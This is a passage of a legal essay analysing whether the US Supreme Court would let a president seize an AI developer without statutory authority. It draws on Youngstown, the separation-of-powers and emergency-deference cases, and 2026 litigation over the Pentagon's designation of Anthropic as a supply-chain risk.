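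The comparison with Zivotofsky is weaker still because a seizure would affect private property. Zivotofsky was denied the wording he wanted in his passport, while the AI company would lose control of its business and perhaps permanently lose the secrecy of its model weights. Congress would also have to pay for the taking, as Justice Douglas pointed out in the steel case. Kennedy's reasons for letting the President speak with one voice abroad do not explain why the President should be able to incur that expense alone.

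### How long a practice has to last

An argument from past practice depends less on the Constitution's text. In Jackson's second category, years of acquiescence by Congress can support a president's claim to a power. The justices have disagreed about whether practice matters in the third category. Kennedy relied partly on practice to defeat a statute in *Zivotofsky*, while Roberts answered that acquiescence does not matter when a president claims the power to disregard a statute. If the existing seizure laws amount to a refusal by Congress, the argument from practice would fail under Roberts's reasoning, regardless of how many seizures past presidents carried out.

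If the Court considered past practice, it could choose between two main versions of the test. Justice Frankfurter's historical gloss, from the steel case, is the more demanding because it requires a long, unbroken practice that Congress knew about and never questioned.

The second version comes from the US Supreme Court's decision in *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014). The Constitution lets a president fill vacancies temporarily "during the Recess of the Senate." In January 2012, during a three-day gap between very brief Senate sessions, President Obama used that power to appoint three members of the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions. A soft-drink distributor that had lost before the board argued that the appointments were invalid.

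All nine justices ruled for the distributor, but five, including Sotomayor and Kagan, first read the President's power broadly because of what earlier presidents had done. Presidents had made appointments during breaks within a Senate session since 1867. For about two centuries, they had also used recesses to fill vacancies that already existed when the recess began. The Senate resisted that second practice in the 1860s but later gave up. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote for the majority that practice can matter even when it began after the founding and even when people dispute its nature or length. Frankfurter's requirement that nobody had ever questioned the practice had become less strict.

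Past practice was also why Obama lost. Breyer could not find any appointment made during a break within a session that was shorter than ten days, so he treated shorter breaks as presumptively too short. He left an exception for very unusual circumstances, which a lawyer defending an AI seizure would surely quote. But the lack of earlier examples would still count against the President in an AI case, as it did against Obama.

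Breyer also quoted *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), where Marshall wrote that practice should carry weight on doubtful questions about the powers of elected officials when "the great principles of liberty are not concerned." Breyer recognized that the separation of powers can itself protect liberty, but he did not treat this limit as a bar to using history. The AI company would point out that *Noel Canning* did not involve the government taking anyone's business.

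Scalia wrote in a separate opinion, which Roberts, Thomas and Alito joined, that past practice does not create power by itself. It can guide a court when the text is ambiguous, if the practice has been "open, widespread, and unchallenged since the early days of the Republic." A year later, in *Zivotofsky*, Thomas quoted that test and applied it to passports, which presidents had issued since Washington's time. Seizures of industrial plants would have trouble meeting it, because presidents did not regularly use that power until the twentieth century.

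### The newer justices on history

Gorsuch, Kavanaugh, Barrett and Jackson joined the Court after those cases. Two decisions from 2024 show how some of them use history, although both concerned individual rights rather than presidential power.

In *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that disarms people under domestic violence restraining orders. Kavanaugh argued in a concurrence that when constitutional text is vague, reasonably consistent and longstanding post-ratification practice, including legislation, is a better guide than a judge's own policy views. His examples included *Noel Canning*, *Zivotofsky*, *Curtiss-Wright* and Frankfurter's opinion in *Youngstown*. He added that clear text always overrides contrary practice.

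Kavanaugh listed several questions that he did not try to answer, including how widespread a practice must be, how long it must last, and how generally a court should describe it. The answer to the last question could decide an AI case. Government lawyers would describe the practice broadly, as presidents acting to protect the country in emergencies, which they have done since the founding. But no president has taken over a commercial technology company in peacetime without a statute. A court that accepted the broad description would have largely decided for the President before looking at any evidence.

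Barrett is warier of later history. She wrote in *Rahimi* that it can reinforce a text's original meaning or help settle an ambiguity, but that relying on it generally needs some further justification. In her view, tradition "unmoored from original meaning" is not binding law. Gorsuch also emphasized original meaning and warned against judges extrapolating broad new principles from historical materials. Either could reasonably question whether seizures in 1941 are evidence of what "executive Power" meant in 1788.

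The same disagreement had appeared a week earlier in the Supreme Court's *Vidal v. Elster* (2024). A man wanted to trademark the phrase "Trump too small", but federal law bars registering a living person's name as a trademark without their consent. All nine justices upheld the law. Thomas relied on the long history of restricting names in trademarks, but only Alito and Gorsuch joined his opinion in full, according to the ABA Journal's *Does SCOTUS decision in 'Trump too small' case show 'rifts'*.

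Barrett would have rejected Thomas's approach even if his historical evidence had been "rock solid." *Trading Jabs Over Tradition* (2024) recounts her saying that a rule making tradition decisive is just a test invented by judges. Kagan joined her concurrence, and Sotomayor and Jackson joined parts of it. These positions are an imperfect guide to a dispute between the President and Congress, because Kagan and Sotomayor gave practice great weight in *Noel Canning*, where it helped settle how two elected branches share a power.

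### The record of plant seizures

The justices use different methods to weigh past practice, but they would likely reach similar results here because there are few relevant seizures. Frankfurter excluded those backed by a statute or a declared war, which left three from 1941, and he considered these too few to establish a practice.

The best example in Chief Justice Vinson's dissent was probably Abraham Lincoln's seizure of railroads and telegraph lines leading to Washington at the start of the Civil War. Lincoln had no statute authorizing it. But a rebel army was close to the capital, and Congress confirmed his power months later. Six justices ruled against Truman despite that example and everything else Vinson cited.

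No president after Truman appears to have taken over an industrial company on inherent power alone. Frankfurter would have required an unbroken practice, and this leaves a gap of more than 70 years. The government's recent purchases of company shares would not fill that gap, because they began only in 2025 and Intel, the first company, agreed to the sale.

The President's lawyers could argue that Frankfurter's test in *Youngstown* was too strict and that *Noel Canning* replaced it. They would still have to point to past seizures that Congress knew about and accepted. Congress usually accepted seizures by passing laws, and seizures made under those laws don't show that a president can act without one.

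### The Venezuela memo

The executive branch made a much stronger argument from practice in January 2026. On 3 January, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Operation Absolute Resolve, a raid that Congress had not authorized. Pompilio (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela* that the Justice Department published a heavily redacted legal memorandum ten days after the raid. Elliot Gaiser wrote the memorandum as head of the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law allows.

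Gaiser used a test from his office's earlier opinions. Under that test, a military action must serve important national interests, and its expected scope must keep it below a war that Congress would have to authorize, as JURIST's *US Justice Department discloses internal memorandum on capture of Maduro* (2026) explained. He concluded that the raid passed, and wrote that it would "not rise to the level of war in the constitutional sense," according to AP's *Trump administration lawyers blessed US operation to remove Maduro from power* (2026). He also relied heavily on a 1989 opinion by William Barr, who had held the same job before the invasion of Panama, as KEYT reported.

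Presidents of both parties have often used force abroad without Congress's approval, which gives this argument weight, but the record is contested. Just Security's *Congress, the President, and the Use of Military Force in Venezuela* describes repeated attempts in Congress to push back, often through bipartisan resolutions. All of them failed because they lacked the votes or a president vetoed them. Executive branch lawyers can argue that those failures show acquiescence, but a skeptical judge might say that a president cannot treat his own veto as Congress's consent.

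An AI seizure would not easily meet even this generous test. Gaiser relied on assurances that there was no plan for a "substantial and sustained operation" or an occupation of Venezuela, AP reported. The order in the hypothetical puts a cabinet secretary in charge of the company with no end date, so a president relying on the test would at least have to write a different order.

The Constitution makes the President commander of the military, and Presidents have long used it overseas, but they have no comparable role in running American companies. Jackson rejected the argument that sending troops to Korea let Truman take the steel mills. Even if the Venezuela operation was lawful, that would not strengthen the legal case for seizing an AI developer.

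Courts have had few chances to test the executive's view of its power to use force abroad, so many of the legal opinions in this body of practice come from lawyers who work for presidents. Maduro's prosecution in the United States could proceed without such a test. As Rosenblatt noted in Bloomberg Government, the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez-Machain* (1992) that kidnapping a defendant abroad did not bar his federal trial.

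The same office could write a memo approving an AI seizure. Just Security, a national security law publication, observed that the Venezuela memo sets out arguments but leaves the decisive findings of fact and law to the President. A similar memo might persuade officials to enter a data center, but it would not bind a judge. Unlike most people affected by a raid abroad, an AI company could ask a judge to intervene the same day.

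## Does a stronger presidency inside the government mean more power over private companies?

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that President Trump could fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and consumer fraud, even though a statute protected her. It was the largest win for a president in a dispute over control of the executive branch since the 1920s. Lawyers defending the seizure of an AI company would want the justices to count that win in their favor.

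Unitary executive theory is the view that the President must be able to control everyone who exercises executive power. It concerns control inside the government, so it does not establish that a president can seize a private company without a statute. To do that, he has to show that the Constitution gives him authority over people outside the government. People probably confuse the two arguments because both start from the Vesting Clause.

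The steel case shows that a president's control over executive officials does little to establish power over private companies. Truman could have fired Commerce Secretary Sawyer, who ran the seized mills, at any time. Nobody argued that Sawyer should have been independent or that he had disobeyed. Truman still lost, because neither man had legal authority to take over the mills.

### The road to *Slaughter*

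In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court ruled that a president could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent. Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, it unanimously let Congress bar the president from firing FTC commissioners without cause. The justices reasoned that the commission's work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" and so involved no executive power. Congress later created dozens of agencies on the same model.

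The modern Court began cutting back limits on the President's power to fire officials in 2010, and the most important step before *Slaughter* was *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020). Congress had put the bureau under a single director whom the President could fire only for cause. A California law firm under investigation refused to hand over documents, arguing that this arrangement was unconstitutional. Chief Justice Roberts agreed, writing for five justices that all executive power belongs to the President. The Court applied the same rule to the head of a housing finance agency a year later, as the law firm Paul, Weiss recounts, but it left *Humphrey's* standing both times.

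In *Seila Law*, a private business used the unitary executive theory to resist the government. Roberts defended presidential control as a protection for liberty, since voters can punish a president for what his officials do. An AI company challenging a seizure could quote those passages in its brief.

### What *Slaughter* decided

Trump nominated Rebecca Slaughter, a Democrat, to the FTC in his first term. In March 2025 he fired her and the other remaining Democratic commissioner, telling them that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The statute allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office," and Trump alleged none of those. A district court ordered Slaughter's reinstatement, but the Supreme Court suspended that order and took the case before the appeals court had ruled on it.

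Roberts started from Article II, which gives the executive power to one person, the President, and tells him to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed." The President cannot do that alone, so he needs officers. Roberts argued that those officers use power that belongs to the President, and that he can answer to the voters for them only if he can fire them.

The Constitution does not mention firing anyone except through impeachment, so much of the opinion discusses history. In 1789 the First Congress created the departments of foreign affairs, war and the treasury. After a long debate it chose wording that assumed the President could already remove their heads. Roberts read that wording as an acknowledgment that the power came from the Constitution and that Congress could not reduce it. The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies under about 80 statutes,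 and he considered all of that executive work. He wrote that if anything was left of *Humphrey's*, the Court was overruling it.

Justice Thomas joined all of Roberts's opinion in *Slaughter* except Part III-B, where Roberts declined to define the limits of executive power and suggested that the Federal Reserve might be an exception. Thomas did not explain why in that case, but he did in a dissent about the Federal Reserve issued the same day.

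Justice Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson. She argued that the 1789 debate settled only whether the Senate had a say in removals, and left open whether Congress could require a good reason for them. She also pointed out that Parliament had often restricted the Crown's power to fire its officers, and that Congress had protected commissioners from removal since 1887, which more than a dozen presidents had accepted. In her view, the Take Care Clause imposes a duty to carry out the laws faithfully, and the majority had turned it into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws." *A President Unbound*, an article in the California Law Review, argues that the Court effectively overruled decisions besides *Humphrey's*.

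A government lawyer could find support in the ruling. Trump won even though he had acted against a statute, which put him in Jackson's third category, where presidents usually lose. Roberts compared the removal power to the powers to pardon, veto bills and recognize foreign countries, and wrote that Congress has no more control over removal than over those powers. Sotomayor also pointed out that *Humphrey's*, which the Court had just overruled, was the only example Justice Jackson gave in 1952 of a president whose power was at its "lowest ebb."

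The loss of the example probably matters little, since *Slaughter* only adds the firing of officials to the short list of subjects Congress cannot regulate. Jackson did not think highly of *Humphrey's* either. In another 1952 opinion, which Roberts quoted, Jackson called the word "quasi" a smooth cover for the Court's confusion. Near the end of *Slaughter*, Roberts cited *Youngstown* to show that the President is "not all powerful."

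### The governor who kept her job

The same day, the Court refused to let Trump remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, while her lawsuit continued. He had announced her firing in August 2025 over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The vote was 5–4, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Roberts wrote the opinion, and only he and Justice Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases.

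The Federal Reserve Act lets a president remove a governor "for cause." The government argued that no court could review the president's judgment about what counts as cause. Roberts rejected that argument and held that Trump had to give Cook notice of the evidence and a chance to respond, although the act mentions neither. He upheld the for-cause requirement itself because he considered the Federal Reserve a descendant of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which the founding generation had kept free of presidential control.

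Justice Thomas would have used *Slaughter* to strike down the Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal, if the Court reached the question. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Gorsuch, objected that the Court was settling hard questions on an undeveloped record. Justice Barrett thought the Federal Reserve's constitutional status was outside the case, and saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) quotes Justice Kavanaugh's statement that any end to the governors' protection "must occur through the legislative process."

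*Cook* would help an AI company if the President claimed authority under a seizure statute. Section 3816, for instance, lets him take a plant only after its owner refuses or fails to fill a military order. If he said that he alone could decide whether the company had refused, its lawyers would answer that he made much the same argument about "cause" in *Cook* and lost. The government would correctly reply that Roberts relied heavily on the Federal Reserve's unique history, and that no AI developer has a comparable one.

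### Immunity and the steel mills

*Trump v. United States* (2024) looks more promising for a president, because Roberts based the opinion on Jackson's categories. A grand jury had indicted Trump on charges of trying to overturn the 2020 election. By six votes to three, the Court gave former presidents absolute immunity from prosecution for using powers that belong to the President alone, at least presumptive immunity for their other official acts, and none for private acts.

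Roberts called the President's exclusive powers "conclusive and preclusive." Jackson had used those words in the steel case to warn that courts should examine any claim to such a power with caution. Roberts used them to describe an area where Congress may not legislate and courts may not second-guess the President. A White House could be tempted to describe an AI seizure as an exercise of such a power.

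But the label does not create a power, and Roberts's examples were pardoning, removing officials and recognizing foreign countries. He added that courts may rule that a president lacks the authority he claims, citing Truman's seizure of the steel mills. So in the opinion that did most to protect presidents from prosecution, six justices treated *Youngstown* as the standard example of a president exceeding his authority.

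Presidential immunity from prosecution would also be irrelevant to the company's lawsuit, which would be against the cabinet secretary and would ask a judge to stop the seizure. The immunity ruling does reduce the President's personal risk in ordering a seizure, since the order would probably count as an official act and carry at least presumptive immunity. That may make a president bolder. But Truman seized the steel mills without any such ruling, so fear of prosecution was probably never the main restraint.

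### What "the executive Power" includes

The majority and the dissent in *Slaughter* both cited the law professor Saikrishna Prakash on the events of 1789. He is a leading defender of a broad reading of the Vesting Clause. In *The Executive Power over Foreign Affairs* (2001), he and Michael Ramsey argued that eighteenth-century readers understood executive power to include the conduct of foreign relations. Thomas's theory of residual powers in the Jerusalem passport case is similar.

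Julian Davis Mortenson disagrees. In *Article II Vests the Executive Power, Not the Royal Prerogative* (2019), he surveyed a large body of writing from before and around the founding and concluded that "executive power" meant the power to carry out laws and instructions. Kings' other powers, including war and diplomacy, belonged to a larger bundle called the royal prerogative. If Mortenson is right, the Vesting Clause gives a president no power to act until there is a law to carry out, so a seizure without a statute fails.

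The seizure is not much easier to justify under Prakash and Ramsey's reading. The residual presidential power they describe covers foreign affairs but excludes lawmaking and spending, even when the subject involves other countries. An order that puts a cabinet secretary in charge of an American company changes the rights of its owners and staff and commits the government to pay for what it takes. In *The Imbecilic Executive* (2013), Prakash went further and argued that the original Constitution gave presidents no general power to take extraordinary measures in a crisis, such as seizing property.

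So the President needs a third reading of the Vesting Clause, broader than the other two, that includes something like what John Locke called prerogative. Locke meant a ruler's power to act for the public good without legal authorization, and sometimes against the law.

English history offers this reading a little support. In 1606 the judges advised that the king's men could dig on private land for saltpeter, an ingredient of gunpowder, because the defense of the realm required it. A government lawyer might compare model weights to saltpeter, since both are strategic materials. But in the 1760s William Blackstone, whose work the founders knew well, wrote that only the legislature could make an owner give up property for the public good, and that it had to pay in full.

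Even the British Crown lost this argument, in *Attorney-General v. De Keyser's Royal Hotel* (1920). During the First World War, the government had taken over a London hotel to house military staff and claimed that the royal prerogative let it do so without owing compensation. The House of Lords ruled that Parliament had already covered such takings by statute, so the Crown had to follow the statute and pay. The justices who voted against Truman because Congress had prescribed other procedures reasoned similarly.

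### Do votes on officials predict votes on property?

Three of the six justices in the *Slaughter* majority, Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, had voted against the same president's tariffs earlier in the year. That makes it harder to assume that the six favor presidential power in general and would therefore favor a seizure.

Older cases also show that justices who agree about the president's control over officials can disagree about his power over a citizen. Justice Scalia was the only dissenter in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), where he argued that Congress could not shield a prosecutor from presidential control. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), he argued that the government had to charge or release an American citizen it was holding as an enemy combatant, unless Congress suspended the right to challenge detention. Justice Thomas shared Scalia's view of the president's power to remove officials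 but sided with the government in *Hamdi*.

Chief Justice William Howard Taft, who wrote *Myers*, is an even better example. He had been president, and in a 1916 book he denied that presidents have any undefined reserve of power to use whenever the public interest seems to call for it. He was less strict in office, where he ordered the land withdrawal that the Court later upheld in *Midwest Oil* and did so without clear statutory authority. But the government already owned that land.

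There is some connection between the two. The three justices who dissented in the tariff case, Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh, were all in the *Slaughter* majority. Roberts's opinion also quotes Alexander Hamilton's praise for an executive who can act with secrecy and "dispatch," and a president in an AI race would borrow that language. Roberts used it to explain why the country has one president instead of a council. That is a separate question from whether the president may take a company, but a sympathetic justice could overlook the difference.

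### Executing which law?

The company's stronger argument is that unitary executive theory counts against the seizure. Roberts justified presidential control over executive officers by describing their work as carrying out acts of Congress. He quoted Taft's statement that the Vesting Clause was "essentially a grant of the power to execute the laws." He also wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties. A cabinet secretary who seized an AI company without a statute authorizing it would have no such mandate to execute.

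Thomas joined that part of the opinion, despite the broader view he took in the passport case. He could reconcile the two by saying that the clause covers executing the law at home and conducting diplomacy abroad. Under that reading, an American company would still fall on the domestic side.

*Slaughter* also weakens the President's argument from past practice. Sotomayor relied on 140 years of laws protecting commissioners from removal, and Roberts replied that no branch may claim power by "adverse possession," the rule that lets a long-term trespasser become an owner. If that history could not give Congress the power to restrict removals, a few plant seizures in 1941 are unlikely to have given presidents the power to seize factories.

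The argument has limits, though. Roberts said expressly that the Court was not defining the bounds of executive power. Six justices have also now accepted that the Vesting Clause contains at least one important power it does not name, since the removal power appears nowhere in the Constitution's text. Roberts cited, among other sources for that power, Hamilton's first *Pacificus* essay of 1793, a classic statement of the broad reading. Hamilton argued that the clause grants executive power in general and that the specific powers listed after it are only the main examples.

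Government lawyers would argue that if the clause contains an unwritten power to fire, it should also contain an unwritten power to protect the country in an emergency. The best answer is that Roberts derived the power to fire from the president's job of executing the law, which he cannot do through people he does not control. He can execute every law without owning or running an AI company. That answer seems likely to persuade most of the six, but *Slaughter* does not require them to accept it.

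### More power through the agencies

*Slaughter* gives presidents more power over private companies in one practical way. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the President can now likely fire members of dozens of commissions at will. Congress gave those commissions broad authority over business, and a president can now direct how they use it by threatening to fire members who resist.

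Gorsuch joined the majority but devoted his concurrence to this problem. He pointed out that a business out of favor with the White House might survive an investigation by one agency and then face a hostile rule from a second and an in-house trial at a third. Congress would have trouble taking back these agency powers because a president could veto the bill. Gorsuch wanted the Court to limit them instead, partly by requiring clear authorization from Congress for extraordinary powers.

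Several of these agencies can affect an AI developer. The FTC can investigate how it handles personal data and what it claims to customers, and has won billions of dollars in penalties from other technology companies. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees much of the electricity system that data centers depend on. If a developer sells shares to the public, the Securities and Exchange Commission regulates what it tells investors.

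None of these agencies has a general power to take over a company. The FTC has come closest to acting against a model directly. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, a photo app company that had used customers' pictures to build facial recognition technology, and the settlement required the company to delete the models it had trained on them. Such an order wouldn't give the government a copy of the model, but it would seriously threaten a company whose main asset is its weights. The company would have to base its challenge on the FTC's statutes, and *Youngstown* would be of little use.

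## Would the Court accept the President's word that the race with China is an emergency?

A president who seized an AI company would tell the Supreme Court that the country was in a race it had to win, and the justices would probably believe most of it. Judges are badly placed to second-guess a president about a foreign threat, so they usually defer, which means they accept some or all of the executive's judgment in place of their own.

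But this president would need deference on both facts and law. How close Chinese developers are, and how much harm losing to them would do, are questions of fact. Whether the Constitution lets him take over an American company is a question of law, which courts answer for themselves, so he could persuade the justices of every fact and still lose. In the 2026 tariff case, Trump had declared emergencies over drug smuggling and trade deficits. The Court ruled against him because IEEPA, the emergency economic powers law, does not authorize tariffs, so it did not have to decide whether those emergencies were real.

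### Truman's emergency was real

In 1952 the government filed affidavits from Defense Secretary Robert Lovett and other officials about how a steel strike would affect the war in Korea. Lovett said American forces were "holding the line with ammunition and not with the lives of our troops." Chief Justice Vinson noted in dissent that the steel companies had given no reason to reject the President's finding of danger. Justice Black didn't reject it either, but after recounting Truman's belief that a stoppage would endanger national defense, he asked what law gave Truman the power to act on it. The threat of a strike was real, since the union struck for 53 days after the ruling.

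An emergency based on an AI race is harder to prove than one based on a steel strike. A strike has a date and the government can count tons of steel, but the claim that a lost lead in AI would be permanent is a prediction, and experts disagree about it. Under Black's reasoning, the difficulty of proof would hardly matter, because even a proven emergency gives a president no new power.

If a judge ties the President's power to the gravity of the emergency, as Justice Clark did, then accepting the President's account of the danger would bring the judge close to accepting the President's power as well. This is probably the only way the President's word could decide the case.

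### The travel ban

Government lawyers would surely cite *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018). In September 2017 Trump issued a proclamation, his third such order, limiting entry by nationals of eight countries, most with Muslim majorities. He said some of those governments shared too little information for American officials to vet their travelers, and that others posed further risks. The challengers argued he had gone beyond the immigration statute and that his real motive was hostility to Muslims. As a candidate he had called for "a total and complete shutdown of Muslims entering the United States."

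The Court upheld the ban by five votes to four. Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Justices Kennedy, Thomas, Alito and Gorsuch, started with the statute, which lets a president suspend the entry of any class of foreigners whenever he finds that admitting them would harm the country's interests. Roberts wrote that it "exudes deference to the President in every clause." Congress had let the President decide whom to keep out, when, for how long and on what terms. He only had to make a finding, and Trump had made one after several agencies reviewed conditions worldwide. Roberts doubted that a court could ask how persuasive the finding was.

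Roberts considered Trump's statements as evidence of motive but applied a very lenient test. He asked whether the policy could reasonably rest on some justification other than religious hostility, and decided that it could. He also separated facts from law, much as a court would have to in an AI case. He wrote that courts do not defer to the government's reading of the First Amendment, but that its evaluation of the underlying facts deserves "appropriate weight."

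Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ginsburg, reviewed Trump's statements in her dissent and concluded that a reasonable observer would see anti-Muslim hostility as the main reason for the ban. She accused the majority of repeating the logic of *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), in which the Court upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Justice Kagan joined a separate dissent by Justice Breyer, who wanted a lower court to find out whether officials were granting the exemptions and waivers the proclamation promised.

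Roberts replied that *Korematsu* had nothing to do with the travel ban, but he repudiated it anyway as "gravely wrong the day it was decided" and quoted the 1944 dissent of Robert Jackson, who wrote the three categories. *Korematsu* shows how badly deferring to the government on facts can go. The Justice Department admitted in 2011 that its lawyers had withheld from the Court an intelligence report that undercut the military's claims.

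Black also wrote *Korematsu*, and Frankfurter and Douglas voted with him. In 1944 the three accepted the military's judgment about a threat, and Congress had backed the military by making it a crime to disobey its orders. Eight years later they refused to let Truman act without Congress.

*Hawaii* is a weak precedent for seizing an American company. Roberts deferred to a finding that Congress had told the President to make, but the order in the hypothetical relies on no statute. The ban also applied to foreigners abroad, who have no constitutional right to enter. Roberts himself relied on that difference when he contrasted the forced relocation of citizens, which he called "outside the scope of Presidential authority," with "denying certain foreign nationals the privilege of admission." An AI developer would be defending data centers and model weights it already owns, which the Fifth Amendment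 protects, rather than seeking a privilege.

The ruling could still help the President against a narrower claim by the company that he had seized it out of spite. His lawyers would ask for the same lenient review of motive. Four of today's justices joined the opinion that applied it.

### Congress acts against TikTok

*TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025) concerned a threat from China, and no justice dissented. Congress had passed a law in April 2024 that gave TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, 270 days to sell the app's American operations. If it did not, app stores and hosting services could no longer carry TikTok in the United States. The government feared that China would force ByteDance to hand over data on the app's 170 million American users. TikTok argued that the fear was speculative and that the law violated the freedom of speech.

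In an unsigned opinion, the Court assumed that the First Amendment applied but upheld the law. It found that keeping the data from China was an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech. It gave the government's "informed judgment" substantial respect, partly because evidence about new threats of this kind is hard to get.

So an AI company's lawyers would probably gain little by arguing that Chinese technology poses no danger. They would do better to argue that the President alone had judged the danger serious enough to act on. In TikTok's case, Congress made that judgment and also chose the remedy and the deadline, which put the government in Jackson's first category. ByteDance could also sell the app to a private buyer and keep the money, and the government would not run it.

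In a separate opinion agreeing with the result, Justice Gorsuch said he was glad the Court had ignored classified evidence that the government submitted but did not show TikTok's lawyers. A president's most alarming evidence about Chinese AI would very likely be classified too, and Gorsuch at least would be reluctant to rule for the president based on it.

The AI company would point out that Trump did not treat the Chinese threat as urgent once the Court had accepted it. He repeatedly postponed enforcement of the TikTok law during 2025, which left the app in ByteDance's hands long after the deadline for selling it.

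### Troops for Chicago

*Trump v. Illinois* (2025) is a better guide to how the justices treat a president who claims an emergency at home. In October 2025, Trump called 300 members of the Illinois National Guard into federal service to protect immigration officers and federal buildings around Chicago, and also sent members of the Texas Guard. A statute lets the President do this when he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws of the United States." A district judge discounted the government's account of the violence and blocked the deployment. The government asked the Supreme Court to suspend her order while the case continued.

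Just Security observed that, as the weeks passed without a ruling, it became clear the justices were considering legal questions that went far beyond deference. The case had at first looked like a dispute about facts. The justices had asked both sides what "regular forces" means, although Illinois had agreed with the government in the lower courts that the phrase means civilian federal officers. On 23 December, they refused the government's request, six to three.

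Roberts, Sotomayor, Kagan, Barrett and Jackson concluded that the phrase probably means the military. On that reading, the President first has to show that he may lawfully use soldiers to enforce the law in Illinois. Federal law generally forbids using soldiers that way, and the government had not identified any authority for an exception. The five justices expressly left open whether a court can review a president's findings under such a statute.

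Justice Kavanaugh agreed with the result on a narrower ground. He thought Trump had not yet made the determination the statute requires, that the military was unable to do the job. Kavanaugh added that a president would have "great discretion" in making that determination.

Justice Alito, joined by Thomas, would have let the deployment go ahead. He described rioters attacking an immigration facility, cars ramming a Border Patrol vehicle, and more than 30 injured officers. He relied on *Martin v. Mott* (1827), a War of 1812 case in which the Court held that the President's decision to call out the militia was conclusive. Alito thought that even if *Mott* did not settle the matter, the district judge owed Trump "a modicum of deference." Gorsuch dissented separately and listed questions he considered unresolved, including whether courts can review such a presidential declaration at all.

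The five justices in the majority found that Trump had not met a legal condition, so they could rule without deciding whether the violence was as bad as he claimed. The same approach would be easier in a seizure case, because the whole dispute would be about the President's lack of legal authority.

*Martin* would not help a president who acted without a statute, because the ruling depended on one. A 1795 law let the President call out the militia under certain conditions, and the Court held that he alone could judge whether those conditions existed. The case could help a good deal if the President invoked the law that lets him take arms plants "when war is imminent" and announced that war with China was imminent. Alito and Thomas might well consider themselves bound to accept his judgment. He would still have to persuade the Court that the law covers an AI company.

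Alito and Kavanaugh also discussed the protective power, a president's claimed inherent authority to protect federal personnel, property and functions. Government lawyers might try to stretch that power to cover a company whose models run on military networks. Alito cited *In re Debs* (1895), which extended federal protection to the railroads that carried the mail during the Pullman strike. But there the government asked a court for an order against the strikers and left the railroads with their owners. Even if soldiers guarded a data center for months, the President would gain no right to the model weights stored there.

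### The Pentagon turns on Anthropic

No court has ruled on the seizure of an AI company, but two courts have reviewed the government's claim that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, endangered national security. The two courts disagreed.

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's terms barred several uses, including lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That fall the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but refused to drop those two.

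On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which lets the government shut a company out of military contracts. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel its services because it was essential to national security. It is hard to see how the company could be both a supply-chain risk and essential to national security.

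Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. He threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency to make them comply" if the company was unhelpful while agencies switched to other products. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic.

The formal paperwork followed within days under two statutes, and Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. According to its appeals brief (Anthropic, 2026), the Washington case concerned 41 U.S.C. § 4713 and the California case concerned 10 U.S.C. § 3252.

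### Retaliation, said the court in California

The California case ended in Anthropic's favor on 27 August with the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin accepted that the government deserved deference on national security, but found that it had very little to support its judgment.

The Pentagon's entire analysis was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael mainly feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. But undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Government lawyers then argued that the company might secretly corrupt a future version. The Pentagon, however, tests every new model before deciding whether to install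 it, and the lawyers conceded that other companies' models were just as opaque.

The remaining justification was a loss of trust, which the memo blamed largely on Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech. She pointed out that officials had not acted as though they feared sabotage. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Federal agencies later worked with the company on Mythos, a newer model it was offering for cybersecurity.

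Lin also found that the government had violated due process by giving Anthropic no notice or chance to respond. A real emergency can excuse both omissions, but the government had not shown one. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a military system, and in her view that did not describe a supplier that argued openly about contract terms. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic.

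Lin quoted *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) on the limits of deference. The Court wrote there that national security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role." Roberts wrote that opinion, and he drew on it for his distinction between facts and law in the travel ban case.

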